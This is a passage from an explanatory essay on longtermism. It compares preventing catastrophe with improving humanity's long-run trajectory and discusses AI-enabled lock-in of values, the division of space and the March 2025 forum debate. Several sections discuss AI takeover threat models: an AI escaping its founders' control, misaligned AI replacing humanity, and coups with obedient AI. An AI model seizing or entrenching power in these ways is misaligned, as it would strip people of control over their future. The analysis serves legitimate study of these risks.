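The model applies to any lasting difference, including better laws or values, but Tarsney suspects that these fade sooner. A later government can repeal a good law, and if reformers fail today, others may succeed next century. Both problems are less serious for efforts to prevent extinction. Thorstad also doubts that the argument extends far. In *The scope of longtermism*, he grants that a long-term cause can be a good choice for a philanthropist who is free to support any cause, but he thinks few other decisions are like this.

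### Is extinction really an exception?

Schwitzgebel (2023), in *The Washout Argument Against Longtermism*, argues that nothing we can do now, including preventing extinction, gives us good reason to expect a noticeable benefit more than a billion years from now. To show how easily people can invent stories about such a distant future, he makes a case for starting a nuclear war. In his example, the war has a 5 per cent chance of killing everyone but otherwise frightens the survivors into taking more care, which lowers the risk of extinction from 2 to 1.9 per cent per century. The overall chance of surviving the next 10,000 years would then rise from 13.3 to 14.0 per cent.

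Schwitzgebel, who doesn't want a nuclear war, argues that we have no good way to tell whether this story is better than the usual one, in which we help the distant future by avoiding disasters. That seems right about the year one billion, but it doesn't settle whether we can influence the time before then. A tyranny that lasted a million years would still be far longer than all of recorded history. Schwitzgebel himself supports work on the next several hundred years.

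MacAskill also doubts that extinction is special, but he draws the opposite conclusion. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), he guesses that if humans died out and most other mammals didn't, another species would have a better than even chance of building a civilisation on Earth. He also thinks there is around a 50 per cent chance that aliens would eventually settle our part of the universe. If both chances were exactly 50 per cent and independent, our region would have only a one in four chance of staying empty after human extinction. In the other cases, preventing extinction would change which civilisation lived here. Someone who expected the replacements to be as good as us should therefore value preventing extinction at a quarter of the usual figure.

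An AI that permanently took control from humanity would probably go on to build a growing civilisation of its own. People who want to prevent this for the sake of the far future must therefore believe that an event this century can have a lasting effect on what kind of civilisation exists, and that they can tell which kind is better. If they are confident of this, it would be odd for them to refuse to say whether a permanent tyranny would be worse than a free society.

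This reply works against anyone who worries about AI takeover because of its long-term effects but expects the effects of everything else to fade. It doesn't show that any other effects will last. A sceptic could still say that human societies tend to converge again over time, while human and AI civilisations would not.

### What lasted in the past

Constitutions are a good test, because their drafters usually want them to endure. *The Endurance of National Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton) finds that only half last more than nineteen years. Many end very early, and University of Illinois (2007) gives typical lifespans of about 10 years in Africa and 12.4 in Latin America. *The Lifespan of Written Constitutions* (Elkins, Ginsburg and Melton, 2007) finds that wars and other crises destabilise constitutions, and treats ambitious leaders as a principal threat.

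If constitutions failed at a steady rate and half were gone after nineteen years, the rate would be about 3.6 per cent a year, around 270 times the rate at which Tarsney's extinction project breaks even with space settlement. A constitution would have less than one chance in a thousand trillion of lasting a thousand years. But the United States Constitution has been in force since 1789, and at that rate only about one in 5,700 would last so long. Elkins and Ginsburg's project covers only some 760 constitutions, so a few must be much more durable than most.

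Christianity and Buddhism have lasted around two thousand years or more and have outlived the states in which they began. Tarsney suggests that values can endure when ideas, traditions and institutions support one another, as they do in long-lived religions. However, a religion can keep its name and scriptures for much longer than it keeps its founders' values. Believers today disagree with their predecessors about many things, including slavery and how to treat heretics.

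Destroying a religion can have a more lasting effect than founding one. Between 1209 and 1229, Pope Innocent III's crusade against the Cathars, an unorthodox Christian sect in southern France, killed about 200,000 of them, and by 1350 the sect had vanished from Europe. But violence doesn't always have a lasting effect. In the 1550s, Mary I of England burned Protestants and ordered her subjects to attend Catholic Mass, and a few years later Elizabeth I outlawed the Mass.

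Economists have looked for subtler effects. In a typical study of historical persistence, they might compare districts where a colonial power once forced people to work with districts where it didn't, and find that the first group is still poorer centuries later. Many such studies report strong effects. In *Understanding Persistence*, Kelly rechecked 25 of them from leading journals and found that the effects typically shrank by more than half, leaving most of the well-known results statistically insignificant.

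Neighbouring places tend to resemble one another, which makes studies of persistence hard to interpret. If wealth rises steadily from north to south, it will correlate with anything else that does, whether or not one caused the other. A hundred neighbouring districts may also provide much less independent evidence than their number suggests. Conley and Kelly (2024), in *The Standard Errors of Persistence*, suspect this explains the unusually strong statistical results in these studies. Some of the effects may still be real, but the literature is a weak basis for claims about even a few centuries.

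We can't infer much about millions of years from any of this evidence. An institution with a 90 per cent chance of surviving each thousand years would be more durable than almost anything in history, but its chance of lasting a million years would be 0.9^1000, or less than one in 10^45.

We also can't assume that the future will be as unstable as the past. AI might remove the usual causes of a dictatorship's fall, and technology might likewise remove other causes of change, so change might slow down or stop. MacAskill compares history to a roulette ball, which moves unpredictably while the wheel spins but always comes to rest in a slot. The comparison shows that a long period of upheaval can end, but to argue that the current one will, we need to know what would stop it.

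### How AI could preserve a goal

The fullest account of how AI could do this is *AGI and Lock-in*, a report by Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, AI that can do roughly any mental work a person can. They call a feature of the future locked in if it was notably uncertain before some point and is much less uncertain afterwards. A locked-in society can therefore keep changing within a narrow range of possibilities. For example, it might go through booms and busts for ever.

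MacAskill summarises their argument with the example of a world power that wants its constitution to last indefinitely. The power first trains an AI to understand the constitution and to have the goal of enforcing it. Unlike today's judges, who have to guess what dead authors meant by a few thousand words, the AI could hold a far more detailed account of what the founders wanted, including how they would have decided hard cases.

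The government then stores copies of the AI in several places. An AI's behaviour depends on a long list of numbers, called weights, which computers can copy exactly. Suppose there are five copies, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance of corruption every year, and a machine compares them annually and restores any copy that differs from the majority. The goal is lost only if three or more copies fail in the same year, so the chance of losing it within a million years is about 1 per cent. With nine copies, the chance falls to about one in 8 million. These figures assume that the copies fail independently, but a flaw in the machine that compares them could ruin all nine at once.

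The AI systems that do the daily work need to learn, and learning might gradually change their goals. To prevent this, the government can reload the original system from storage and ask it whether its successors still follow the constitution. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton and asking them, rather than the Supreme Court, what the United States Constitution means.

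Finally, the AI needs the power to enforce its judgements. It could run the country itself, or the government could build every police and military robot to obey the constitution and to stop anyone from building robots that don't. Such a regime would never have to pass power to new people who may have other ideas, as ordinary regimes do every few decades.

Even without a dictator, two rival countries could sign a treaty and build AI systems to enforce it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to identify their goals. Some of these treaties would be very useful, such as one that prevented a war neither side wants.

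People could also preserve their values by changing themselves or their children. MacAskill imagines Stalin uploading his mind in the 1950s and filling the Politburo, the police and the army with copies of himself. Parents or governments might choose the beliefs of the next generation. A religious zealot might edit his own mind so that no evidence could shake his faith. The physicist Max Planck thought science advances largely because older scientists die and younger ones have better ideas. If moral progress works similarly, people who never die or who design their successors could halt it without intending to.

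Much of this depends on technology that doesn't exist. Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this may be the most important century in history, conceded on his blog, Cold Takes, that lock-in is a weak point of his case. He called his main discussion of it "pretty hand-wavy" and noted that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman have since supplied much of the missing argument, but nobody has tested whether an AI would keep a complicated goal for even a century.

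### Who gets the stars

A second argument is that choices made during the transition could have lasting effects even if no single power rules the world. Military strategists call a situation "defence-dominant" when holding territory is much easier than taking it. Castles and trenches gave defenders that advantage until attackers found ways round them, but settled star systems might keep it permanently. An attacker would have to send its forces across several light years, while the defenders could draw on the energy of a whole star. If each group can hold whatever it has, the first division of space could last as long as the stars do.

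Groups might still trade star systems or give them away, but what each group could trade would depend on its initial share. The flaws of any rule for dividing up space would therefore last. Allocating star systems first come, first served would permanently favour the fastest settlers, and auctioning them would permanently favour the richest groups.

This could happen soon after AI begins to accelerate technology. MacAskill estimates that a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would be enough to send small, very fast spacecraft to every star in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. Each would carry an AI and tiny robots to build industry on arrival, and radio telescopes to receive further instructions. Collecting that much energy would be an enormous project, but a civilisation with advanced robots might finish it much sooner than we would expect.

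The first group to send ships to other stars wouldn't necessarily claim most of the galaxy. Suppose one group launches a year before its rival, at 98 per cent of the speed of light, and the rival's ships travel at 99 per cent. The rival overtakes it after about 97 light years. The Milky Way is roughly a thousand times as wide as that, so the slower group gets only its immediate neighbourhood. An early lead is decisive only if the leader can block its rivals' launches, or if everyone's ships are already about as fast as ships can be.

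### What could still bring change

Exact copying protects a goal from random errors, but it also preserves any mistake in the original. If the founders misjudge their AI's goals, they lock in goals other than those in their constitution. If the AI escapes their control during the transition, the result is an existential catastrophe. Even a faithful AI would have to apply its instructions to things the founders never imagined, such as new kinds of minds, and two equally faithful copies might disagree about what the founders would have said.

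Revolt is a smaller danger to such a regime because its soldiers can't defect and its citizens want what the rulers want. Defending a star system, by contrast, only keeps outsiders out. A colony could hold its system for a billion years while its people overthrew one government after another or forgot what the first settlers wanted. The first division of space would then determine which settlers each population descends from, but much less about how people live. Settlers who wanted their values to last would also need a way to preserve them within their own systems.

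Natural disasters would pose little threat to either arrangement if backups or colonies were far enough apart. New technology is more worrying. MacAskill expects technological disruption to end once a civilisation has discovered nearly everything it can, but a regime has to survive until then, and one new weapon could make star systems easy to conquer. It may also be much easier to destroy a star system than to capture it, in which case groups might keep their territory but live under threat. The arrival of aliens could also upset any arrangement.

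The rulers might also choose to change the regime. A dictator could grow bored, repent or hand over power, and founders who expect to learn more would include a way to amend their constitution. MacAskill counts a future as locked in even if the rulers could change course, as long as they never will. It is hard to predict whether a mind that might live for a million years will ever change course. But the rulers most willing to reconsider are also the least likely to make their regime permanent. Fanatics have the strongest reason to remove every means of changing it, so any regime that does last for millions of years may well have been founded by people who were too sure of themselves.

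### From ten years to millions

A group doesn't need any of this technology to start locking in its power. MacAskill describes a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of holding power for only ten years. They use those years to secure the next twenty, and those twenty to secure the next forty. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

A regime could last for a very long time if its annual risk of falling kept declining. With a constant 10 per cent chance of falling every decade, it would have about one chance in 38,000 of lasting a thousand years. Suppose instead that it faces a 10 per cent risk in the first decade and the same risk in each later period, but each period is twice as long as the last. It would then have a 12 per cent chance of surviving twenty periods, which add up to more than 10 million years. If the risk per period also halved each time, it would have about an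 81 per cent chance of lasting for ever. The last two figures assume that the rulers can keep making their hold on power more secure, which no government has ever managed for long, though AI might make it possible.

A government that ends up holding power permanently might not intend to at first. If rapid progress in AI gives many people the means to make biological weapons, a government will have good reasons to adopt sweeping surveillance for a few years. The cameras and police robots it uses for this would also make it hard to remove from power. Its leaders could then argue that whoever replaced them might be much worse. Almost anyone with strong values can make that argument for staying in power a little longer, and leaders who expect to live for centuries would have selfish reasons to accept it.

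Good values could spread in a similar way. The framers of the United States Constitution couldn't have planned for AI, but if the country leads in developing it and builds their liberal principles into lasting institutions, decisions from the 1780s will have shaped the very long run. So a choice can have permanent effects even if nobody can make them permanent at the time, as long as they last until someone can.

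MacAskill guesses that events this century will remove about a third of the variance in how good the future could be, mostly through things other than extinction or AI takeover. A sceptic might put the figure much lower, but even a modest chance of lock-in greatly increases how long a choice's effects can be expected to last. If a reform has a 90 per cent chance of fading as constitutions do, after an average of 27 years, and a 10 per cent chance of becoming part of something that lasts a million years, its expected duration is about 100,000 years, almost all of it from the million-year case. Most of what people do now will probably have no lasting effect, as the sceptics say. The exceptions would be choices that affect who holds power, and what they want, when lock-in becomes possible, although people may not be able to steer those choices well enough to do good.

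### Choices still open in 2026

One open choice is how much decision-making to hand to AI. The most important factor for the long run is whether people can later take it back. A city that lets AI run its traffic lights can take back control next year, as long as it keeps some engineers who know how to run them. A country might find it much harder to take back control of lawmaking if its ministers could no longer write or judge a law without AI.

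Lawmakers also have to decide whether digital minds could ever own property, vote or refuse work. Granting or denying these rights could be hard to reverse, because people who owned digital minds would resist losing valuable property, and digital minds that had the vote could use it to protect their right to vote. A temporary law that parliament had to renew every few years would leave more room to correct a mistake, at least while few such minds exist.

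The rules for space are similarly unsettled. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 forbids countries to claim territory there, but it has no rules for dividing billions of star systems among people who can reach them. Control over who can leave Earth may matter sooner. On Forethought's podcast, Tom Davidson and the researcher Avi Parrack discuss why SpaceX could give the United States around 99 per cent of the world's launch capacity once its Starship rocket is flying, and whether the country could use that lead to keep its rivals out of space. A fair division will probably be harder to negotiate after one country has a launch monopoly to protect.

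## How does improving the trajectory compare with preventing catastrophe?

If choices made now can affect the very long run, people who want to help have to decide how to divide their effort. A researcher could spend next year looking for ways to keep AI systems under human control, or designing rules to stop a small group from using obedient AI to seize power. For a long time, people concerned with the long-term future usually advised prioritizing catastrophe prevention.

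### Why catastrophe came first

The advice goes back to Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003), which begins by estimating what is lost by delaying space settlement. The Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, has roughly 10^13 stars, and Bostrom supposes that 10 billion people could live around each. If people live for about a century, each second of delay loses more than 10 trillion possible lives.

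Bostrom concludes that reducing existential risk (broad) should come before speed, even though this argument seems to favour developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, and our actions could realistically delay settlement only by years or decades. If people have a billion years to use these resources, arriving ten years late loses a hundred-millionth of the total, while a 1 per cent chance of never arriving loses a hundredth in expectation. Bostrom therefore considers a one-percentage-point reduction in existential risk (broad) worth a delay of more than 10 million years.

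He later turned this conclusion into a rule he called maxipok. He proposed that people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity as a whole should maximise the chance of avoiding an existential catastrophe in the broad sense.

The calculation shows that safety matters more than speed, but it doesn't compare safety with other ways of improving what people eventually do with the stars. Using every galaxy 1 per cent better for a billion years would also be worth about 10 million years of delay.

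Beckstead makes this objection by setting out Bostrom's argument in steps. The future could be enormous, so its expected value is enormous, so maximising humanity's long-term potential matters most. Some of our actions reduce existential risk by more than a ridiculously small amount. Bostrom concludes that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions affect existential risk. But that doesn't follow, because other actions might do more for humanity's potential.

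Beckstead revises Bostrom's argument by replacing "reduce existential risk" with "change our development trajectory". His conclusion is that what we should do depends mainly on how our actions change that trajectory, whether by preventing a catastrophe or in some other way. Anyone who accepts Bostrom's conclusion should accept Beckstead's too, but Beckstead's could be true even if Bostrom's is false.

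Bostrom replied that we can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until it says only "do what is best", which is certainly right but useless. He called this "perfect sterility". His reply is a fair defence of rules of thumb, which have to leave something out, but it defends maxipok only if what maxipok leaves out doesn't matter much.

### When maxipok would be right

*Beyond Existential Risk* calls the assumption that would make maxipok a good rule "Dichotomy". It holds that nearly every likely future is either close to worthless or close to some very high value, and that nothing we do can give a future a value in between.

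Suppose bad futures are worth between 0 and 1 points, and good ones between 99 and 100. Improving a future within either group gains at most 1 point, while turning a bad future into a good one gains at least 98. Considering only the probability of a good future would therefore leave out very little of the value at stake.

People might believe in Dichotomy because they expect survivors to converge on the best way to live, because they think value soon levels off, or because they think the best uses of resources are vastly better than all others. All three reasons are open to serious doubt. Even if one is correct, different groups could divide up space, with some using their share well and others badly, leaving a future of middling value.

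*Beyond Existential Risk* adds an argument from averaging. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that Dichotomy is true and every future is worth either 0 or 100, and a 50 per cent chance that futures could fall anywhere between 0 and 100 with equal probability. Averaging the two views gives a 40 per cent chance of a future worth between 10 and 90, so her overall expectations don't fit Dichotomy, even though she thinks it is as likely to be true as not.

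The argument fails if far more is at stake when Dichotomy is true. For example, if the best futures are worth 100,000 if Dichotomy is true and at most 100 if it is false, the values from the second case barely affect the average, so the average looks dichotomous again.

The paper finds little reason to expect this difference in stakes. Powerful people could ignore a moral truth, so a lot could be at stake even if civilisations don't converge. This answers the argument that they will converge only if there is a moral truth, and that little is at stake if there isn't one. A low upper limit on value doesn't make the best futures any better under any of the five methods the paper considers for putting moral views on a common scale. Two of the five methods raise the stakes if the best uses of resources are vastly better than the rest, but under those methods the most extreme views also determine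 every result.

So we should expect some chance of middling futures. That doesn't mean anyone knows how to improve them, and a person could reject Dichotomy but still work on survival because it seems more achievable.

Another defence of maxipok is that the effects of everything except extinction fade over time. *Beyond Existential Risk* points out that this would support a narrower rule of preserving some civilisation that began on Earth. A civilisation run by misaligned AI would satisfy that rule, so the rule gives no long-term reason to work on AI alignment.

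### Survival times flourishing

MacAskill and the economist Philip Trammell compare the two goals in Forethought's supplement, *The Basic Case for Better Futures*. They write the chance of survival as S and the value of the future given survival as F, on a scale where the best feasible future is worth 1. The expected value of the future is then S × F.

Removing all risk of catastrophe would raise S to 1, and perfecting the future would raise F to 1. The gains are:

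removing all risk: F − SF = (1 − S)F

perfecting the future: S − SF = S(1 − F)

With S at 0.8 and F at 0.1, raising S to 1 gains 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02, or 2 points out of 100. Raising F to 1 gains 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, or 72 points, which is 36 times as much. Raising F to just 0.125 would do as much good as removing all the risk.

In general, the ratio between the gains is:

S(1 − F) / ((1 − S)F)

We can also write this as S/(1 − S) divided by F/(1 − F). The ratio is greater than 1 when S is greater than F, and equals 1 when they are the same, whatever their value.

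| S | F | Gain from removing all risk (points) | Gain from perfecting the future (points) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 98 | 9,801 |
| 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 90 | 361 |
| 0.8 | 0.1 | 2 | 72 | 36 |
| 0.5 | 0.1 | 5 | 45 | 9 |
| 0.65 | 0.5 | 17.5 | 32.5 | 1.9 |
| 0.1 | 0.1 | 9 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0.95 | 19 | 4 | 0.2 |

MacAskill and Trammell consider ratios from 1.9 to 9,801 reasonable, and their own estimate is around 100. People who expect survivors to reach a near-best future on their own would choose something like the last row, where survival is the larger problem by a factor of about five.

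Nobody will perfect the future or remove all risk, so the ratio is more useful for comparing small steps. Closing 1 per cent of the gap between F and 1 gains 36 times as much as closing 1 per cent of the gap between S and 1. But raising each figure by one percentage point gains 0.8 points from flourishing and 0.1 from survival, a ratio of only 8. MacAskill and Trammell prefer the first comparison, though neither shows which step would be harder to take.

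Because the two factors multiply, someone who expects other people to succeed in improving the future has more reason to work on survival.

### Actions that affect both

Many actions change both the chance of catastrophe and the quality of the future. *Beyond Existential Risk* separates the two effects by comparing an action, x, with a baseline, b, in which the person wastes the time or money:

overall impact = (Px − Pb)Kb + Px(Kx − Kb)

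P is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and K is the expected value of the future if humanity avoids one. The first term is the action's "existential impact", which comes from changing P. The second is its "trajectory impact", which comes from changing K.

The world government in the paper's earlier example removes a 1 per cent risk of extinction but makes the future 5 per cent less valuable. If the future without it is worth 100:

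existential impact: (1 − 0.99) × 100 = 1

trajectory impact: 1 × (95 − 100) = −5

The overall impact is a loss of 4 per cent of the future's value. Someone following maxipok would still form the government, because under maxipok only the odds of catastrophe matter.

Both effects can also be positive. Suppose a treaty that slows AI development raises the chance of avoiding catastrophe from 80 to 82 per cent, and raises the value of the future if catastrophe is avoided from 10 to 11. Its existential impact is 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and its trajectory impact is 0.82 × 1 = 0.82. About four fifths of the benefit would come from a better future, even if the treaty's negotiators were thinking only about survival.

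### The same word for different things

These comparisons use different definitions of "catastrophe". Maxipok and the decomposition in *Beyond Existential Risk* both use Bostrom's broad sense. MacAskill and Trammell count only events this century that practically guarantee a future within 0.1 percentage points of zero value. The organisers of a March 2025 public debate used "extinction" to mean the end of all intelligent life that originated on Earth, including AI.

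| Definition | A permanent human tyranny worth 5 out of 100 | A permanent AI takeover with almost no value |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow sense | Survival | Catastrophe |
| Broad sense (maxipok and the decomposition) | Catastrophe | Catastrophe |
| S and F model | Survival | Catastrophe |
| March 2025 debate | Survival | Disputed |

A follower of maxipok and someone who works on F might therefore both want to prevent the tyranny and disagree only about whether it is also worthwhile to raise a future's value from 40 to 80.

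### Can anyone improve the trajectory on purpose?

A problem can be enormous and still be a poor one to work on. Effective altruists, who try to do as much good as they can with limited resources, usually judge a problem by how much is at stake, how neglected it is, and how tractable it is, meaning how much progress extra work would bring.

David Manheim (2025) argues in *but is increasing the value of futures tractable?* that improving the long-term future is much less tractable than preventing catastrophe. We know roughly where the greatest risks come from, and we can at least try not to cause them. But survivors could end up in an enormous variety of futures, and hardly anyone has explored them. The same action might help in some and do harm in others, and we don't know how likely each is. There is also little historical evidence that anyone can deliberately steer a civilisation over thousands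 of years.

Dividing power among many countries might prevent a worldwide tyranny, but it might also make it harder to stop ruthless competition from destroying what people value. Someone who couldn't tell which danger was greater wouldn't know whether dividing power was a good idea, however much was at stake.

Tyler John replied to Manheim that people could build powerful AI systems with stable goals that we understand well. Such systems could overcome the natural obstacles that usually make plans fail, so whoever chose their goals could predict the outcome. Derek Shiller argued more generally that technology may help people design institutions that sustain themselves. Manheim answered that making AI pursue goals we understand is already the aim of alignment research, which most people see as work to prevent catastrophe.

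John and Shiller respond well to the worry that nothing will last, but less well to the worry about doing harm. An AI that keeps its goals for a billion years could do harm for that long if people gave it bad goals. Nick Laing suggested in the same discussion that people have done best by fixing concrete problems in their own time. The campaigners who abolished slavery or won votes for women didn't need a theory of the distant future to know which direction was better.

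Forethought accepts that work on flourishing is less tractable than preventing catastrophe, perhaps by a factor of 10 to 100. Individual companies or countries can stockpile protective equipment or pay for alignment research, but rules for space or digital minds may need international agreement. Some improvements would also meet opposition, since people who profit from digital minds may not want to give them rights.

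MacAskill and Trammell's main reply is that flourishing is also 10 to 100 times more neglected than preventing catastrophe. People don't want to die, so they will probably spend more on preventing disasters as the danger becomes clearer, but hardly anyone would pay to make sure that people use distant galaxies well. The United States government values a statistical life at about $10 million when it decides how much to spend on safety. At that value, Americans should be willing to pay over $1 trillion to reduce the chance of a catastrophe that kills all of them by 0.1 percentage points.

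In the symposium Tremlett hosted that March, he and Christopher Clay doubted that this figure shows what people would pay to avoid extinction, because officials designed it for much smaller decisions. Another participant, OscarD, pointed out that the popularity of preventing extinction makes that work less neglected but also easier, because those doing it have more allies.

MacAskill and Trammell estimate that flourishing is about 100 times larger in scale than survival. They think it is also more neglected but less tractable, and that these two differences roughly cancel out. That would make flourishing about 100 times as pressing, but they conclude only that it is at least "in the same ballpark" as survival. MacAskill calls tractability the strongest argument against his view and the reason he isn't confident that flourishing should take priority.

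They also argue that tractability rarely varies as much as people fear. Suppose that doubling the resources spent on an ordinary problem solves a tenth of it. For a problem ten times less tractable, each doubling solves a hundredth, so solving a tenth takes ten doublings, or about 1,000 times the original resources. Few problems are that hard unless they are impossible in theory or nobody has any plan for solving them. But this reasoning assumes that the work improves the future. If a project is as likely to make the future worse as better, by the same amount, its expected benefit is zero no matter how few people work on it.

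MacAskill is more impressed by the history of AI safety. A decade or so ago, he thought the problem was intractable, and there was almost nowhere to work on it or donate. Now there are dozens of organisations. This is an encouraging precedent for building a field, though a field can grow without solving its problem.

John also had a more cynical objection, that trajectory changes are "just longterm power grabs" by people with particular values, though he admitted this was oversimplified. The objection applies more to someone who wants to give AI a complete moral theory than to someone who wants to prevent dictatorship, since preventing a dictatorship leaves more people able to decide for themselves.

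### Worlds that only just survive

Preventing a catastrophe is worth less if the world would have gone badly anyway. MacAskill and Trammell give an example with two equally likely worlds, one well run and one badly run. In the well-run world, F is 19 per cent and the risk of catastrophe is 2 per cent. In the badly run world, F is 1 per cent and the risk is 38 per cent. The averages are 10 per cent for F and 20 per cent for the risk, as in their main example.

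If a project prevents a catastrophe that would otherwise have happened, the chance that we are in the badly run world is 0.38 / (0.38 + 0.02) = 95 per cent. The future it saves is then worth 0.95 × 1 + 0.05 × 19 = 1.9 per cent on average, about a fifth of what we might have assumed. Removing all risk would gain only about 0.4 percentage points instead of 2.

The correlation could also run the other way. If computers can do far more with the same number of calculations than we thought, AI may become dangerous sooner, but a good future could also contain more value. The worlds with the highest risk of catastrophe would then also be the ones where preventing it gains the most. MacAskill and Trammell find this less convincing but admit that it is debatable.

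### If catastrophe is close

Estimates of the risk vary widely, partly because people are estimating different things. In Tremlett's symposium, Moorhouse put the chance that all intelligent life from Earth goes extinct this century well below 1 per cent, mainly because AI would probably survive even if humans didn't. MacAskill guessed that there was a 1 to 5 per cent chance of reaching a point this century from which such extinction would eventually follow. Greg Colbourn, who campaigns for a global moratorium on developing superintelligence, estimated that without one there is about a 90 per cent chance that misaligned superintelligence will wipe out the biosphere this century.

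Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, said at the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026 that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", according to Forbes Australia's report *'Sock puppets'* (2026).

A high risk of catastrophe doesn't by itself make survival the larger problem. If the risk is 50 per cent and F is 0.1, raising F to 1 would gain nine times as much value as removing all the risk. With F at 0.1, the two gains are equal when the risk is 90 per cent.

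But when the risk of catastrophe is high and near, timing is a reason to put survival first. Forethought concedes that new fields take years to produce results, and that work on flourishing looks better if artificial general intelligence is at least three years away. Alignment research already has trained people and methods to build on. If AI takes over in 2029, a plan for dividing up the galaxy that would have been ready in 2035 won't help. People who expect a takeover soon should therefore put most of their effort into preventing one, unless they can improve the trajectory just as quickly. A coup using obedient AI could happen in the same few years, so work to prevent that is urgent too.

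People who think survival is unlikely also find it harder to plan for what comes afterwards. If we survive, it may be because of a surprise, such as a war that destroyed the main data centres or an unexpectedly strict treaty. A careful plan for regulating today's leading AI companies might then be little use.

Thorstad questions whether preventing a catastrophe this century secures a long future. Suppose each century humanity survives is worth 1, and the risk of extinction is 20 per cent in every century. The expected value of the future is then 0.8 + 0.8² + 0.8³ and so on, which adds up to 4. Removing all the risk this century, but not later, raises the expected value to 1 + 4 = 5, a gain equal to the value of one century.

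The gain is the same if the risk is 1 per cent per century, because the expected value rises from 99 to 100. Preventing extinction this century has astronomical value only if later centuries are much safer. If the risk falls from 20 per cent now to one in a million per century afterwards, removing this century's risk gains about 200,000 centuries' worth. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen, citing this work in the symposium, agreed that the case for longtermism depends heavily on such a "time of perils", a period of great danger followed by lasting safety.

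This is a serious objection to the claim that preventing catastrophe is overwhelmingly important, but it also applies to improving the trajectory. Better laws and values are worth less if civilisation will last only a few centuries. MacAskill and Trammell assume that we can't affect the chance of surviving later centuries, so it cancels out when they compare survival with flourishing. It wouldn't cancel out if we compared either with curing diseases today.

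### The March 2025 debate

Users of the Effective Altruism Forum spent a week in March 2025 debating whether extra effort does more good by reducing the chance of our extinction or by increasing the value of futures in which we survive. Participants placed themselves on a scale and could explain their positions in Tremlett's *Discussion Thread* (2025).

The most common reason for prioritising extinction prevention was tractability. One participant, Buck, thought that improving good futures was probably more important but much less tractable. Tremlett also worried about imposing our values on the future, since he would probably now reject many visions that he would have accepted a century ago. He thought that more moral views support preventing extinction than support any other plan for the future. In favour of improving the future, Shiller argued that nearly everyone has a reason to prevent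 extinction, while few people are thinking about how to reach a worthwhile future.

A count of the votes would be hard to interpret because people read the question differently. *Existential Choices Debate Week* defined "extinction" as the end of all intelligent life from Earth. Under that definition, it wouldn't count as extinction if AI killed every human and then built its own civilisation, so most AI safety work counted as improving the future. Owen Cotton-Barratt voted using this definition and, because he thought AI risk deserved the most attention, disagreed that preventing extinction should come first. William Kiely ignored the definition and agreed fairly strongly that it should.

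A forum member called jackva thought the question wasn't very useful, because few projects clearly serve one goal and not the other, and debating the choice in public could alienate potential allies. That is a good objection to dividing people into two camps. But someone choosing between two AI safety projects may still need to know whether to prefer the one that also makes dictatorship less likely.

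### When survival might be bad

Raising the chance of survival is good only if F is positive. Suppose F is −0.05, because surviving futures contain slightly more bad than good on average. With an 80 per cent chance of survival, the expected value (EV) is −4 points, and removing all risk of catastrophe lowers it to −5. MacAskill and Trammell assume that F is positive, but several participants in the 2025 debate didn't. John Salter thought the far future would be bad on average, and that reducing extinction risk therefore "just multiplies its negative EV".

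Whether F is positive can depend on how much weight we give to suffering. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that bad things such as suffering deserve around 4 to 10 times as much weight as good things such as happiness. Suppose, using invented numbers, that surviving futures contain good things worth 12 and bad things worth 2 on average, before weighting. If bad things count 4 times as much, the total is 12 − 8 = 4. If they count 10 times as much, the total is 12 − 20 = −8, so the choice of weight within MacAskill's range could determine whether we should want civilisation to survive.

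MacAskill still suspects that improving good futures is usually a higher priority than preventing astronomical suffering, though he is far from certain. He expects people to miss opportunities for good more often than they create terrible things, and he notes that many researchers who tried to reduce the risk of such suffering concluded that they didn't know how. People who give suffering much more weight would disagree, but they face the same practical difficulty.

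Expecting a bad future doesn't imply that one should try to cause extinction. When Colbourn asked Salter why he wasn't trying to, Salter answered that it would be hard without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing people. Preventing cruelty to digital minds is a much better aim for someone with this view, since it would also appeal to people who want civilisation to survive.

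### People who don't count the far future

Some people think it is good to make people happy, but not to create extra happy people. They can still care about extinction because it would kill everyone now alive. In 2003, Bostrom estimated that sudden extinction would take about 40 years of life from each of roughly six billion people, or 240 billion years. Reducing the risk by one percentage point would therefore save an expected 2.4 billion years of life. On this view, he thought, preventing extinction would be very important but wouldn't automatically outrank fighting poverty and disease. If people alive today might live long enough to benefit from settling space, they would also have a reason to want technology sooner, even if that increased the risk somewhat.

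A similar moral view led Michael St Jules to the opposite priority. He argued in the symposium that preventing extinction helps only the billions of people who would otherwise die, whereas an astronomical number of future beings could live well or badly if we survive. MacAskill objected that almost anything we do changes who will exist, so improving the future doesn't make the same individuals better off. St Jules replied that creating a happy person can be better than creating a less happy one, even if creating either is no better than creating nobody.

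Manheim pointed out that people can want to prevent extinction without being longtermists or even utilitarians. They might care mainly about the next two or three centuries, for example. John replied that they would still need some idea of what those centuries would be like to compare survival with other goals. If a dictatorship that relies on AI could arise within a few decades, many people alive today would have to live under it, so even someone who cares only about them has a reason to work on both preventing extinction and improving the trajectory.

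## What should people aim for if nobody knows the best destination?

To improve the trajectory, people need some idea of what a better one would be like, but they disagree about that even when they agree about the facts. A hedonist might want to fill the galaxy with happiness machines, while an environmentalist might want to leave it untouched. Everyone could also be wrong. Most societies have accepted something that later generations found monstrous, and ours is probably no exception.

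Moral antirealists, who deny that there is a moral truth, face the same difficulty. They can aim for whatever they would prefer after ideal reflection, as Forethought suggests, but they don't yet know what that is. Meanwhile, companies and governments are making decisions about AI that could last for a very long time.

### Blueprints and warnings

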